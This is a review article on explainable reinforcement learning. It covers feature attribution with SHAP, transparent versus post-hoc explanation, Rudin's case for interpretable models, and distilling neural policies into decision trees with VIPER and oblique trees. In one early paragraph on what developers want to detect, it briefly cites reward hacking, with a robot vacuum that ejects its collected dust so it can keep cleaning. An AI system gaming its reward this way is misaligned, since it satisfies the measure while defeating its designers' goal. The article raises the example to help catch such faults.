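# Transparent and post-hoc explanation in reinforcement learning, and the limits of SHAP, LIME and BreakDown

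## Reinforcement learning agents and what there is to explain

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment, such as a board game, a simulated robot, a road network or a harbour with a ship to dock. The agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and shifts towards the actions that bring more reward in the long run. Many of the most capable agents store what they have learned as numbers in a neural network, which are hard for people to interpret. Explainable reinforcement learning is the field that tries to make such agents' decisions understandable. Some researchers build agents whose decision rule a person can read directly (transparent agents). Others analyse an agent after training (post-hoc explanation), often with SHAP, LIME or BreakDown, three tools designed for ordinary prediction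 models.

### States, actions and rewards

At every step the agent receives a description of its situation, the state *s*, and chooses an action *a*. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, which is a single number. Researchers usually model this loop as a Markov decision process, in which the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. The state is made up of state features, such as speed and distance for a vehicle or the content of each square on a game board. An episode is one run from start to finish, such as a single game.

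The agent's policy, π, is its rule for choosing actions, and π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action *a* in state *s*. A deterministic policy assigns probability 1 to one action in each state.

A reward concerns one step, but the agent's task is to collect as much as possible over many steps. The total from some point on is the return:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 if the next action earns it and as 9 if the action after that does.

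Chance can affect both the environment and the policy, so the return can vary from run to run. Value functions give the expected return. V(s) is the expected return from state *s* when the agent follows its policy, and Q(s,a) is the expected return when it first takes action *a* in *s* and then follows the policy. Both depend on the policy, and in practice the agent has only estimates of them. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) describes designs that differ in what the network computes. A deep Q-network estimates Q(s,a), and the agent can pick the action with the highest estimate, while A3C trains a policy and a value function together. Anyone explaining an agent therefore has to choose which output to explain.

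*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) illustrates these terms with a numerical example in which a self-driving car passes two junctions. The sign at the first junction points right and gives the distance to the destination as 10 miles; the sign at the second points left and gives 2 miles. Each action earns a reward of −1, arrival earns an extra 10, and there is no discounting. A car that follows the arrows receives −1 at the first junction and −1 + 10 = 9 at the second, so V(s) is 8 at the first junction and 9 at the second.

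### Why a neural policy is hard to read, and who wants to read it

The car's policy fits in a two-line table, but tables grow fast. Minesweeper on a four-by-four board with two mines has about 175,000 states, according to Beechey and colleagues, and a person could look up any row of such a table without learning much about the strategy. When the state contains continuous measurements or camera images, even storing the table becomes impossible. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) gives this as the reason agents rely on function approximators, most commonly neural networks.

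A network replaces the rows with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. They act together on every input, so an engineer cannot expect to find one that stands for a rule such as "brake when the gap is short". The network is also only one possible cause when an agent misbehaves. Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez (2020), in *Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the fault may equally lie in the reward function, the way the designers encoded the observations or the training algorithm.

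Developers want explanations to help them find faults such as reward hacking, in which the agent exploits a badly specified reward. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that ejects the dust it has collected so it can keep cleaning. Its reward is high, so a developer who watches only the reward curve will miss the problem.

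An operator, by contrast, has to decide whether to rely on the agent, sometimes in a single case. Doctors who receive treatment recommendations and supervisors of industrial plants both face this decision. Auditors and regulators have to certify that a system complies with the law, and Heuillet and colleagues list them as a separate audience with its own aims, such as fairness and privacy. A convincing explanation of one decision is of limited use to an auditor, who has to vouch for the agent in situations that have not yet come up.

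Little is known about how well existing methods serve any of these people. Of the 238 papers that Saulières counts as directly within the field, only 55 tested their method in a user study.

### Three questions about one decision

An explanation of an agent may address why it took this action now, why it predicts this return, or what it needs to observe to do well. Beechey and colleagues call these the explanation of behaviour, of predictions and of outcomes. The answers can differ even for one car at one junction, such as a car that follows the arrow on the sign, ignores the distance, and turns at random if it cannot see the arrow.

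The agent turns right at the first junction because the arrow points right. The quantity to explain is π(a|s), the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. The arrow accounts for all of it, and the distance accounts for none.

To explain why an observer would expect a return of 8 from that junction, we have to explain the estimate of V(s). An observer who knew only that the car was at one of its two junctions, each equally likely, would predict 8.5, the average of 8 and 9. After reading "10 miles", the observer lowers the prediction to 8. The distance helps predict the return even though the car never uses it to steer.

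The arrow determines the car's action at both junctions, but it affects the car's return only at the second. At the first junction, both turnings lead to the destination by routes of equal length, so a car that cannot see the arrow and guesses still gets a return of 8. At the second, a wrong turn takes the car off the map and ends the episode with a return of −1. If the car cannot see the arrow there, it guesses right half the time and its expected return falls from 9 to 4.

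Confusing the questions can mislead people in practice. An operator who wants to know which sensor failure would be dangerous is asking how missing information affects the actual return. An analysis of the value estimate could point to the distance reading, which this car does not use at all. According to Beechey and colleagues, earlier work that applied Shapley values (the rule for dividing credit that SHAP is based on) to agents often left it unclear which of the three it was explaining.

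### Attribution, scope and fidelity

SHAP, LIME and BreakDown all produce feature attributions, which give each feature a number for its contribution to one output. Suppose a driving agent brakes with probability 0.9 in the present state and 0.2 on average. An attribution might credit the short gap to the next car with +0.6, the high speed with +0.15 and the dry road with −0.05. These add up to 0.7, the difference between the braking probability in this state and the average. Such an explanation is additive, meaning that it is a sum of separate feature effects. The numbers mean little unless the reader knows which output is being explained and what baseline it is compared with. They also fall short of a causal account, and Beechey and colleagues warn that Shapley values reveal neither causal mechanisms nor the internal reasoning behind a choice.

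The braking example is a local explanation, since it concerns one decision in one state. A global explanation describes the agent's behaviour as a whole. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) illustrates the difference with driving, where an approaching ambulance matters greatly in a few states and road markings matter in many. Explanations of a sequence of actions fall between local and global, and are much rarer than either. Saulières counts 13 works that explain sequences, compared with 90 that explain single actions and 176 that explain a whole policy.

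Engineers often build a global explanation of an agent from explanations of its single decisions. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025), a study of an industrial compressed-air controller, aggregates SHAP values over many inputs to find the consistently important readings, plots each feature's contribution against its value to check whether the relation is physically plausible, and breaks down single decisions to debug odd cases.

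However, simple averaging can fail badly. Beechey and colleagues prove that, under their definition, each feature's contributions to an action's probability average exactly zero when states are weighted by how often the agent visits them. Each local attribution measures a departure from the agent's average behaviour, and these departures cancel over all visits. Averaging the absolute values of the contributions avoids the cancellation, but no longer shows whether a feature makes the action more or less likely.

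Methods also differ in how much access to the agent they need. A model-agnostic method treats the agent as a black box, feeding in states and recording the outputs, so it works on any agent. A model-specific method depends on a particular type of model. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that affect a decision, can be made with either kind. One can blur a patch of the image and see whether the action changes, which requires only the agent's output, or compute the gradient of the network's output with respect to each pixel, which requires the network's parameters.

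Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches what the explained model does. It is easiest to measure for a surrogate, a simple model fitted to imitate a complex one, because one can run both on the same states and count how often they choose the same action. But the count depends on which states are tested. Milani and colleagues note that a policy learned by imitation is trained only on the states and actions in the example runs and may not be robust in novel situations. A high score on routine driving is therefore weak evidence of fidelity in emergencies. A plain count also treats all disagreements equally, even though a wrong action makes little difference in states where Q(s,a) is nearly the same for every action and can end the episode in others.

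An explanation can be convincing without being faithful. Some systems learn from human-written examples to justify an agent's actions in natural language. Milani and colleagues caution that these justifications may be plausible but not valid, in which case they raise trust in the agent without giving a reason for it.

### How agents differ from ordinary predictors

At any instant, a policy network is an ordinary function that takes in features and outputs an action or a set of probabilities. So, as Gajcin and Dusparic observe, a model-agnostic tool made for a classifier can easily be applied to an agent's choice of action in one state. Agents differ from classifiers when their behaviour is considered over time.

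An agent makes decisions in sequence, and *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI* (2021) stresses that the reward may arrive only after many actions. Gajcin and Dusparic describe a grid world where an agent must pick up a key and open the lock of the same colour, and where some squares are icy and carry a small risk of a large penalty. If a user asks why the agent moved right, a good answer might be that it picked up the blue key some time ago, that it is heading for the distant blue lock, or that it prefers the fast, icy route to the safe one. They conclude that explanations of agents often need more than the features of the current state.

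That conclusion needs some care when a policy has no memory. The current features then completely determine its action probabilities, and the blue key can affect the move only because "holding the blue key" is one of those features. An attribution over the current features can then cover every input to the computation, but it still leaves out how the agent got the key and which later reward made training favour this response.

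Agents differ from classifiers in their data too. The developer of a classifier normally has a fixed training set, but an agent generates its own examples by acting, so successive examples depend on one another, as *Learning to Play* (2026) explains. When the policy changes, the distribution of states also changes. This matters for explanation because many tools need background data, a sample of states from which they draw values for features they treat as missing. Somebody has to choose that sample for an agent, and the choice may affect the attributions for a given decision, because runs from early in training contain different states from runs of the finished policy. Surrogates also depend on the states chosen to fit them. *ReShap* (2026) fits its surrogates to all the states that the policy visited in the collected runs, rather than to a small selection, so that they approximate the agent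 across the states it encounters.

Finally, one action may consist of several numbers. The ship-docking agent in *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees* (2022) sets five at every step: the forces of two rotating thrusters (from −70 to 100 kilonewtons), the angles of both (from −90 to 90 degrees) and the force of a sideways thruster (from −50 to 50 kilonewtons). When actions are continuous, the probability of any exact value is generally zero, so there is no useful π(a|s) to divide among the features. Beechey and colleagues divide the expected action instead, which for the ship gives five separate attributions for each state. The same feature may raise the force of one thruster while rotating the other, and the ship's movement depends on all five settings together.

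## Transparent and post-hoc explanation, and the cases between them

The most common way to sort the field is to separate transparent agents from post-hoc explanation. Heuillet and colleagues took this split from *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019), a survey of machine learning in general that shares an author with theirs. The split works for clear cases, such as a five-line decision tree (transparent) and SHAP values for a deep network (post-hoc). Many methods made for agents are harder to place, and different surveys put the same method in different categories.

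### The two sides

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues call a model transparent if a person can understand it on its own, and distinguish three levels of transparency. An algorithmically transparent model is open to mathematical analysis, so a user can understand how it gets from inputs to outputs. In a decomposable model, every input, parameter and calculation also makes sense by itself. A simulatable model is also small enough for a person to think through as a whole, which includes a neural network with a single unit but excludes a very long list of simple rules.

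Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, print a policy that a person can simulate with a pocket calculator. It plays MountainCar, a standard test task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The policy computes three scores from the car's position *x* and velocity *v* and takes the action with the highest score:

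- push left: 0.969*x* − 30.830*v* + 0.575
- do nothing: −0.205*x* + 22.592*v* − 0.63
- push right: −0.763*x* + 8.237*v* + 0.054

Near the valley floor, at *x* = −0.5, a car rolling left at *v* = −0.03 gets scores of 1.02, −1.21 and 0.19, so the policy pushes left. If the car is rolling right at the same speed, the scores are −0.83, 0.15 and 0.68, and the policy pushes right. A reader can see from these scores that the strategy is to push in the direction the car is already moving.

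For models that nobody can read this way, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues list six kinds of post-hoc explanation: text, visualisation, local explanation, representative examples, feature relevance scores and simplification, which builds a new, simpler model from the trained one. They also say that understanding depends on the audience. Even a linear model may need charts before a lay reader can use it.

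Heuillet and colleagues divide transparent agents into three groups. Some learn a compact representation of the state, for example a robot's position worked out from camera pixels. Others learn an explanation alongside the policy, as in reward decomposition, which splits the value estimate by type of reward. The third group is hierarchical agents, in which a high-level part sets sub-goals, such as where a robot arm should next move a cube, and a low-level part carries them out, so a person can follow the plan. They class saliency maps and analyses of the agent's recorded interactions with its environment as post-hoc. In one such analysis, researchers compiled video highlights of an agent playing the arcade game Frogger. In their user study, no single way of choosing the highlights suited every agent.

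Many of the agents classed as transparent contain deep networks. Heuillet and colleagues acknowledge that standard deep algorithms are not inherently transparent, but in practice they count an agent as transparent if its designers built some explanation into it. This standard is much weaker than that of Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, which a deep network fails because a person cannot make sense of each of its parameters.

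Heuillet and colleagues also found that most of the methods they reviewed are specific to one task or algorithm. They therefore recommended Shapley-based methods as a starting point for more general ones, because a post-hoc tool might work on many agents and environments, as SHAP does on other models. Their recommendation covered two different uses of Shapley values. SHAP divides one output among the input features, while Shapley Q-value divides a team's reward among cooperating agents during training.

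In their conclusion, they warn that the methods they presented break a prediction into additive components for particular features, so explanations should also account for interactions between features. The warning also applies to SHAP. If a driving agent brakes only when the gap is short and the speed is high, no pair of separate effects can express that condition. The survey recommends this family of tools and names its main weakness but doesn't say how to repair it.

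### One tree in two roles

Suppose engineers train a neural network to drive a car and then distil it into a small decision tree that copies its actions. If the tree replaces the network in the car, anyone who reads the tree is reading the rule that drives the car. Disagreements between the tree and the original network then affect how well the car drives, not whether the explanation is correct. If the network keeps driving and engineers use the tree only to explain its actions, every disagreement is a false explanation. With 95% agreement and 200 decisions per trip, the tree would explain about ten actions per trip that the car never took.

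The classification here depends on which model chooses the actions. Surveys that go by the tree's origin reach a different conclusion. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues count a rebuilt, simpler model as a post-hoc explanation. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey co-written by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, likewise lists trees extracted from deep agents among post-hoc approximations. Milani and colleagues remark that such an explanation is still the approximated model and not the original policy. That objection is sound when the tree only explains the network's actions, but not when the tree chooses the actions itself. Engineers sometimes have a practical reason to replace the network with a simpler model. Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2026), in *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models*, point out that small microcontrollers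 may be unable to run a deep network.

A tree that only explains the network needs to match it only in the states the network reaches. If the tree controls the agent instead, its mistakes lead to states the network doesn't reach, and it has to choose good actions there too.

Installing the tree does not make the agent transparent if the tree is too big. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (Ringer and Tokic, 2026) notes that trees extracted from networks can be executed but are often too large for people to understand reliably. *SPOT* (2025), which learns tree policies directly, claims transparency only for trees with a bounded depth or number of leaves. Kohler and colleagues distinguish two senses of "too large". A person who wants to reproduce one decision follows a single path, so a big tree may still be easy to use. A person who wants to understand the whole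 policy has to read every branch, and may find a compact neural network easier than a very deep tree. An operator checking one decision may therefore find a tree readable when an auditor vouching for the agent does not.

A tree's transparency also depends on its inputs. In the Atari experiments of *ReShap*, a neural network first compresses four stacked game frames, each 84 pixels square, into 16 numbers, and the distilled tree bases its decisions on those numbers. A person can follow each test in the tree without knowing what the tested number represents in the game. The tree is therefore not decomposable in Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' sense, which requires every input to be readily interpretable. Even if the tree chose the agent's actions, a neural network would still have to process the frames. The researchers used a language model to explain their distilled policies in ordinary English.

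In other designs, an unreadable model selects among readable ones. Deproost and colleagues describe an earlier method in which simple linear policies each control one region of the state space, while a neural network decides which region a state belongs to. A reader can understand each linear policy but not why it controls a given state, and Deproost and colleagues rate the method as a whole as only modestly explainable.

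### Reward decomposition and attention weights

Heuillet and colleagues classify reward decomposition as transparent, while *Interpretable Machine Learning* classifies it as post-hoc. A simulated lunar lander using this method might keep separate value estimates for landing safely and for saving fuel, add them for each action, and take the action with the highest total. If the fuel estimates lead it not to fire the engine, displaying the separate estimates shows the comparison it made, so the explanation cannot diverge from the decision as a surrogate's can. However, deep networks produce the estimates, and nobody can read why they predict high fuel use in this state. The estimates may also be wrong about the world, in which case the display accurately explains a mistaken choice.

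Heuillet and colleagues call the agent transparent because the explanation is part of it from the start of training. But it is not transparent in the strict sense, which requires a decision rule that a person can read as it runs, because a person can follow only the last step of the agent's decision.

Sources also disagree about whether attention-based methods are transparent or post-hoc. An attention mechanism inside a network gives each part of its input a weight and passes on the weighted sum. Heuillet and colleagues class an attention-based agent as transparent because an expert can display its weights. *Interpretable Machine Learning* classes attention-based methods as post-hoc, and Milani and colleagues group them with saliency maps. *Integrating Fairness and Explainability in a Multiple Instance Reinforcement Learning System* (2026) is closer to Heuillet and colleagues' view, since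 it describes attention-based policies for predicting student outcomes as intrinsically showing which pieces of student activity they selected.

The weights are part of the computation, so displaying them involves no approximation. But they can mislead people who read them as measures of importance. Suppose an agent gives weight 0.9 to a nearby car that the network has encoded as 1, and weight 0.1 to a traffic light encoded as 20. The car contributes 0.9 to the sum and the light contributes 2, although the car has nine times the weight. Later layers then transform the sum in ways that the weights do not show.

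*Demystifying the Physics of Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Autonomous Vehicle Decision-Making* (2024) acknowledges that researchers dispute whether attention explains anything by itself, but still treats high attention weights as marking the features that are decisive for a driving policy. *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (2019) makes a more careful claim, which seems about right, that attention maps can uncover "some of" the underlying decision process. If a design completely blocks the parts of the input that the agent did not select, those parts cannot have played a role after the selection. Soft weights don't support even that inference, because they are rarely exactly zero.

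### Later schemes

In *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022) object to the two-way split. They argue that it comes from the study of predictive models and ignores what is special about agents, such as the reward and the policy. They instead sort methods by whether they explain the agent's model, the reward, the state or the task. Their objection has some merit, because "post-hoc" covers methods that have little in common except that they come after training. It includes SHAP values for one action, but also *TREX* (Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026), which clusters an agent's behaviour into segments, trains new policies with one cluster left out, and measures how the balance between competing objectives shifts.

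Milani and colleagues had already proposed a scheme based on the parts of reinforcement learning. Feature importance methods identify what in the current state affected an action. Learning-process methods explain behaviour through past experience or through components of the problem, such as the reward. Policy-level methods describe long-term behaviour. Qing and colleagues object that these categories overlap, since a policy written as a program shows both which features matter now and what the agent does in the long run. They respond by assigning each method to one category by its main objective, but the categories still overlap, and deciding which objective is the main one takes judgement.

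Saulières finds no consensus on any classification scheme and sorts methods by what they explain (a policy, a sequence of interactions or a single action) and how they explain it. The older split between transparent and post-hoc methods remains as one part of the "how". Under interpretable policies, the survey includes both 54 works that learn a readable policy directly and 34 that fit a readable surrogate. Bekkemoen (2024), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning (XRL)*, reviewed 189 studies and produced another taxonomy, linked to questions that users might ask, such as how to get the agent to do something.

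Some papers from 2026 use three groups. Deproost and colleagues distinguish policies that are interpretable by design, learning algorithms that researchers have extended to produce explanations, and insights gained after training. Reward-based explanations therefore get their own group, while distilled policies go into the last one, even when the aim is to run them. *ReShap* also uses three groups but divides them differently. Direct methods design a readable policy, indirect methods train an opaque policy and convert it into a readable one, and post-hoc methods analyze a model that stays opaque. Only the first two count as interpretability. The table shows how much the classifications of two methods differ.

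| Scheme | Basis | Distilled tree | Reward decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heuillet and colleagues | Built in, or added after training | No sub-class for it | Transparent |
| *Interpretable Machine Learning* | Readable model, or approximation of an opaque one | Post-hoc | Post-hoc |
| Milani and colleagues | Part of the agent or its training | Feature importance | Learning process |
| Saulières | What is explained, and how | Whole policy, by surrogate | Single action |
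| Deproost and colleagues | Stage at which the explanation enters | After training | Extended algorithm |

The newer schemes are better for finding a method that answers a given question, but less useful for deciding how far to trust the answer, because Milani and colleagues' "feature importance" category contains both a decision tree that runs the agent and a saliency map that may mislead. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) keeps a version of the old distinction for this reason. It contrasts introspective explanations, which give the true basis of a decision, with post-hoc rationalisations of varying degrees, and says that knowing which kind one has is vital for correcting faults, predicting how critical systems will behave or establishing accountability.

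### Rudin's argument for transparent models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should not rely on post-hoc explanations where the stakes are high. She defines an explanation as a separate model that is supposed to replicate most of a black box's behaviour. If the explanation always matched the black box, people could use it instead. So as long as there is a reason to keep the black box, the explanation must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and a user who cannot tell when it is wrong has grounds to distrust it in every case.

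A surrogate can match a model's outputs and still explain the model wrongly, because the two can use different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a surrogate can use race to imitate a model that does not take race as an input. A decision tree distilled from a driving agent's network could likewise test whether the wipers are on, even if the network responds to the wet road instead.

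The argument is strong against surrogates, but it needs two qualifications. First, an exact explanation can usefully replace the black box only if it is also short. A complete table of a Minesweeper agent's moves would match its policy everywhere without conveying the strategy. Second, an operator can detect some of a surrogate's errors. Since the network's action is known, a system can run a surrogate tree alongside the network and withhold the explanation whenever the two disagree. This check cannot detect a tree that picks the same action as the network for a different reason, or a disagreement in a state that has not come up yet.

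Feature attributions fit Rudin's definition less well. SHAP does not produce a rule that could drive the car, and its values can correctly answer a narrow question without reproducing the network. Rudin objects that such explanations leave out too much. In one example, the saliency maps for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" looked almost the same, so neither could explain why the classifier assigned one label rather than the other. Rudin would call many such outputs summaries of predictions instead of explanations.

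*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes the weaker, more defensible claim that post-hoc methods can succeed in principle, but that standard training optimises a model for prediction and does nothing to guarantee that they will. This claim applies to attributions as well as surrogates, and it allows that tests could show a particular method works on a particular agent.

### What a readable policy can represent

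The main reply to Rudin is that a readable policy may be unable to perform the task well. Suppose the best rule is to brake whenever the gap in metres is less than twice the speed in metres per second. On a graph of gap against speed, the boundary for braking is a sloping line. A tree that tests one feature at a time can only approximate this line with steps, and a closer approximation needs more branches. Milani and colleagues list this restriction and the inability to handle approximate reasoning among the drawbacks of tree policies. A test that combines features could express the braking rule in one comparison, but Deproost and colleagues note that such tests are harder to read.

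The best policy in a restricted set can never earn a higher expected return than the best policy in a larger set that contains it. If the restricted set contains only the readable policies, the two returns are equal only when one of the best policies in the larger set is readable. So the reply shows that requiring readability may lower the expected return, but not how often it does.

Rudin thinks transparent models often lose almost no accuracy, at least for data with meaningful features. In a project to predict power-grid failures in New York City, algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%, but interpreting the results let the team correct its data, which led to much larger gains. A model with three rules about age and past crimes predicted re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs.

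*Interpretable Machine Learning* gives a theoretical reason to expect this. The set of models that perform nearly as well as the best one, called the Rashomon set, is large for many problems. If it contains a whole neighbourhood of complicated functions, and simple functions can closely approximate complicated ones, then it must also contain a simple function. A developer can train several kinds of model, and if they all perform about equally well, the set is probably large.

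It is less clear that this carries over to agents. Rudin's examples are single predictions from tables of meaningful data, whereas many agents act on raw images over thousands of steps, and one rare error by a readable policy can end the episode. *Interpretable Machine Learning* acknowledges that a sparse rule-based policy that performs well might not exist for a given task, and lists finding a simple test for whether one exists as an open problem.

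Vouros (2023) argues in *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* that developers should not rely on a presumed trade-off with accuracy when choosing between adding explanations to an agent and designing it to be explainable. Kohler and colleagues found in experiments that more interpretable policies do not necessarily perform worse and sometimes perform better, and that no type of policy was best on every task.

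Rudin would allow a black box for a decision that deeply affects people's lives only after the deployer had proved that no interpretable model is similarly accurate. For an agent, that would be very hard to prove. *SPOT* stresses that even finding the best small tree is notoriously difficult, so when a search finds no readable policy that is good enough, the developer cannot tell whether none exists or the algorithm missed it.

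## Policies that people can read: trees, rules and programs

Researchers build readable policies in two ways. In distillation, they train a neural network (the teacher), then fit a readable model (the student) to copy it. In direct learning, the readable policy learns from rewards without a teacher. Distillation is easier because the teacher can supply an action for any state, which turns a hard search into supervised learning.

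### How VIPER distils a network into a tree

A decision tree (the student) can learn to copy a driving agent (the teacher) from records of the teacher's states and actions. But the tree's mistakes take it to states the teacher rarely reaches, such as driving close to the kerb, and the records contain few examples of what to do there. DAgger (dataset aggregation) lets the student drive and trains it on what the teacher would have done in each state the student reaches. In experiments by Kohler and colleagues on simple control tasks and simulated robots, DAgger produced better students than training on the teacher's own runs.

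Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, added to DAgger the idea that some mistakes cost far more than others. Their algorithm, VIPER, works as follows:

1. Run the current policy for several episodes and record the states it visits. The teacher acts in the first round, and the latest tree acts in every later round.
2. Label each recorded state with the action the teacher would take there, and add it to the data from earlier rounds.
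3. Give each state a weight equal to V(s) − min Q(s,a), the teacher's estimate of how much return the worst possible action would lose.
4. Draw a training set from the data, picking states in proportion to their weights, and fit a new tree to it with CART, a standard tree-fitting algorithm.
5. Repeat, then keep the tree that performs best in validation.

Suppose that on an empty road the teacher assigns a value of 50 to keeping speed and 49 to braking. The weight of that state is the difference, 1. Behind a stopped lorry, it assigns 40 to braking and −60 to keeping speed, so the weight is 100. The lorry state then appears 100 times as often as the empty-road state in the training set, and a small tree will use its few tests to get it right. The weight is a little crude because it depends on the worst available action, not the one the tree would wrongly choose. If hard and gentle braking are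 equally good behind the lorry, the tree may still use branches to distinguish them unnecessarily.

When a teacher learns action probabilities but has no Q estimates, VIPER uses the logarithm of each action's probability instead, so a state gets a high weight if the teacher almost never takes one of the actions there.

The reason for weighting by value is an exact relation between the two policies' returns:

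teacher's return − student's return = expected sum of V(s) − Q(s,a) over the student's steps

Here V and Q belong to the teacher and *a* is the student's action. A plain count of disagreements can rank students in the wrong order. Bastani and colleagues give an example that amounts to a corridor with a side door. The teacher walks left, turns off at the door and collects a reward of, say, 30. A student that always walks left disagrees with the teacher only at the door but earns nothing. A student that always walks right earns 29.5 at the far end but disagrees almost everywhere, so the count ranks it below the student that earns nothing.

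Bastani and colleagues also prove a bound on how much worse a student can perform than its teacher. The proof assumes a convex training loss, which decision trees do not have, so for trees VIPER is a well-motivated heuristic without a guarantee.

VIPER extracted a decision tree that wins every point in Pong, as does its teacher, a deep Q-network. The tree's inputs are seven numbers, such as the ball's position and the paddle's speed. It has 769 nodes, whereas DAgger without VIPER's weights needed 7,967. A VIPER tree with only 127 nodes averages 20 points out of 21, so winning the last point takes more than 600 more nodes. A tree with a single test was enough to balance a pole on a moving cart.

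These trees were built to be verified, meaning proved mathematically to behave properly in every state, not only the tested ones. In a simplified Pong, a 31-node tree played perfectly in test games. An automatic solver then found that the paddle can oscillate and miss when the ball starts near the edge of the screen. The researchers added one node at the top of the tree to handle this case, reran the solver, and proved that the repaired policy never loses. Each of these checks took under five seconds. Finding and repairing a fault this way would be hard in a neural network. On the full Pong game, the researchers checked how far a state can change before the policy's action changes. This took under three seconds per state for the tree. For a neural network, a leading tool took between 12 and 649 seconds on four states and ran out of time on a fifth.

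A tree that a solver can check may still be too big for a person to follow. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) rates VIPER's deep trees as not simulatable. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees are much smaller than DAgger's but still do not give the best available balance of size and performance.

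### Learning a tree without a teacher

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which calculates how a tiny change in each parameter would affect the result, then moves every parameter in the direction that improves it. This method gets almost no useful information from a decision tree. If the rule is "brake if the gap is under 20 metres", moving the threshold to 20.1 changes nothing for a car with a gap of 15 or 40 metres, so the gradient in those states is zero. At the threshold itself, the action changes abruptly. The choice of feature can't be adjusted gradually either, because there is no tiny step from testing the gap to testing the speed.

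A soft tree avoids this problem by sending each state down both branches with different weights. A gap of 19 metres might count 60% towards braking and 40% towards keeping speed. The tree then has gradients, but every leaf contributes to every action, so readers can't follow a single path. Developers can restore a readable path by using only the most probable leaf, but this reduces accuracy. In *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control*, Bruninx, Verstraeten and colleagues (2026) fitted soft trees to a neural controller. A soft tree of depth 3 explained 56% of the variance in the controller's actions when it averaged its leaves and 27% when it used only the most probable one. An ordinary tree of the same depth explained 45%, so in this case fitting a readable tree directly worked better than deriving one from a soft tree.

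Two recent methods avoid this last conversion. SYMPOL, by Marton and colleagues (2025), uses hard splits whenever the agent acts and replaces them with a smooth slope only when computing gradients, so developers read the same hard tree that was trained. DTPO, by Vos and Verwer (2024), computes how the tree's outputs should change to raise the return, then fits a new regression tree to the changed outputs, so it never needs to differentiate the splits.

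Programs raise the same difficulty because their structure is also a discrete choice. *Iterative Oblique Decision Trees Deliver Explainable RL Models* (Engelhardt, Oedingen and colleagues, 2023) describes a method by Qiu and Zhu that treats this choice as continuous during training and optimises it together with the program's parameters. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* notes that the method works only if someone first designs suitable low-level building blocks. Verma and colleagues use a neural network to guide a search for short programs, but Engelhardt and colleagues could not reproduce the reported results.

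Early attempts to learn trees directly did badly. Bastani and colleagues tested fitted Q iteration, which retrains a tree policy at every step, on the cart-pole task. After 200,000 training runs it averaged 104 out of 200, while VIPER got a perfect score with a tree containing a single test. In 2023, Engelhardt and colleagues reported that they had still found no way to build successful trees from interaction with the environment alone.

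### Slanted splits and formulas in the leaves

An oblique tree tests a weighted sum of features, so a single split can follow a sloping boundary that an ordinary tree would need many splits to approximate. Engelhardt and colleagues trained oblique trees with a loop similar to DAgger's, in which the best tree so far controls the agent and the teacher labels the states the agent reaches. Their trees solved all seven control tasks they tried. A tree of depth 2 was enough to land a simulated spacecraft, using 31 parameters compared with the teacher's 9,797. Trained the same way, trees that test one feature at a time did not solve the landing task even at depth 10.

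One policy obtained for MountainCar is a single rule based on the car's position *x* and velocity *v*. It pushes right if 0.3072*x* − 34.55*v* ≤ −0.1461 and left otherwise. Near the valley floor, this is the same strategy as the three-score policy quoted earlier.

In several tasks the trees achieved higher returns than their teachers. Engelhardt and colleagues attribute this to the trees' simplicity, which they say helps them generalise. Selection probably contributes too, because at each depth their procedure trains about 110 oblique trees to imitate the teacher and keeps the one with the highest return.

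An oblique rule is short, but that does not make it easy to understand. The rule they found for balancing the pole is

4.904*x* − 0.1829*v* + 19.1497*θ* + 1.5203*ω* ≤ −0.0003

where *x* and *v* are the cart's position and speed, and *θ* and *ω* are the pole's angle and rotation speed. The sum adds metres to radians and has no physical meaning. To find out what mattered, the researchers had to change each weight in turn and measure the return. The angle turned out to be most important, and they could set the weight of the cart's speed to zero without loss. Here one could have guessed as much from the size of the weights. For many other rules, however, the feature with the largest weight was not the one that mattered most.

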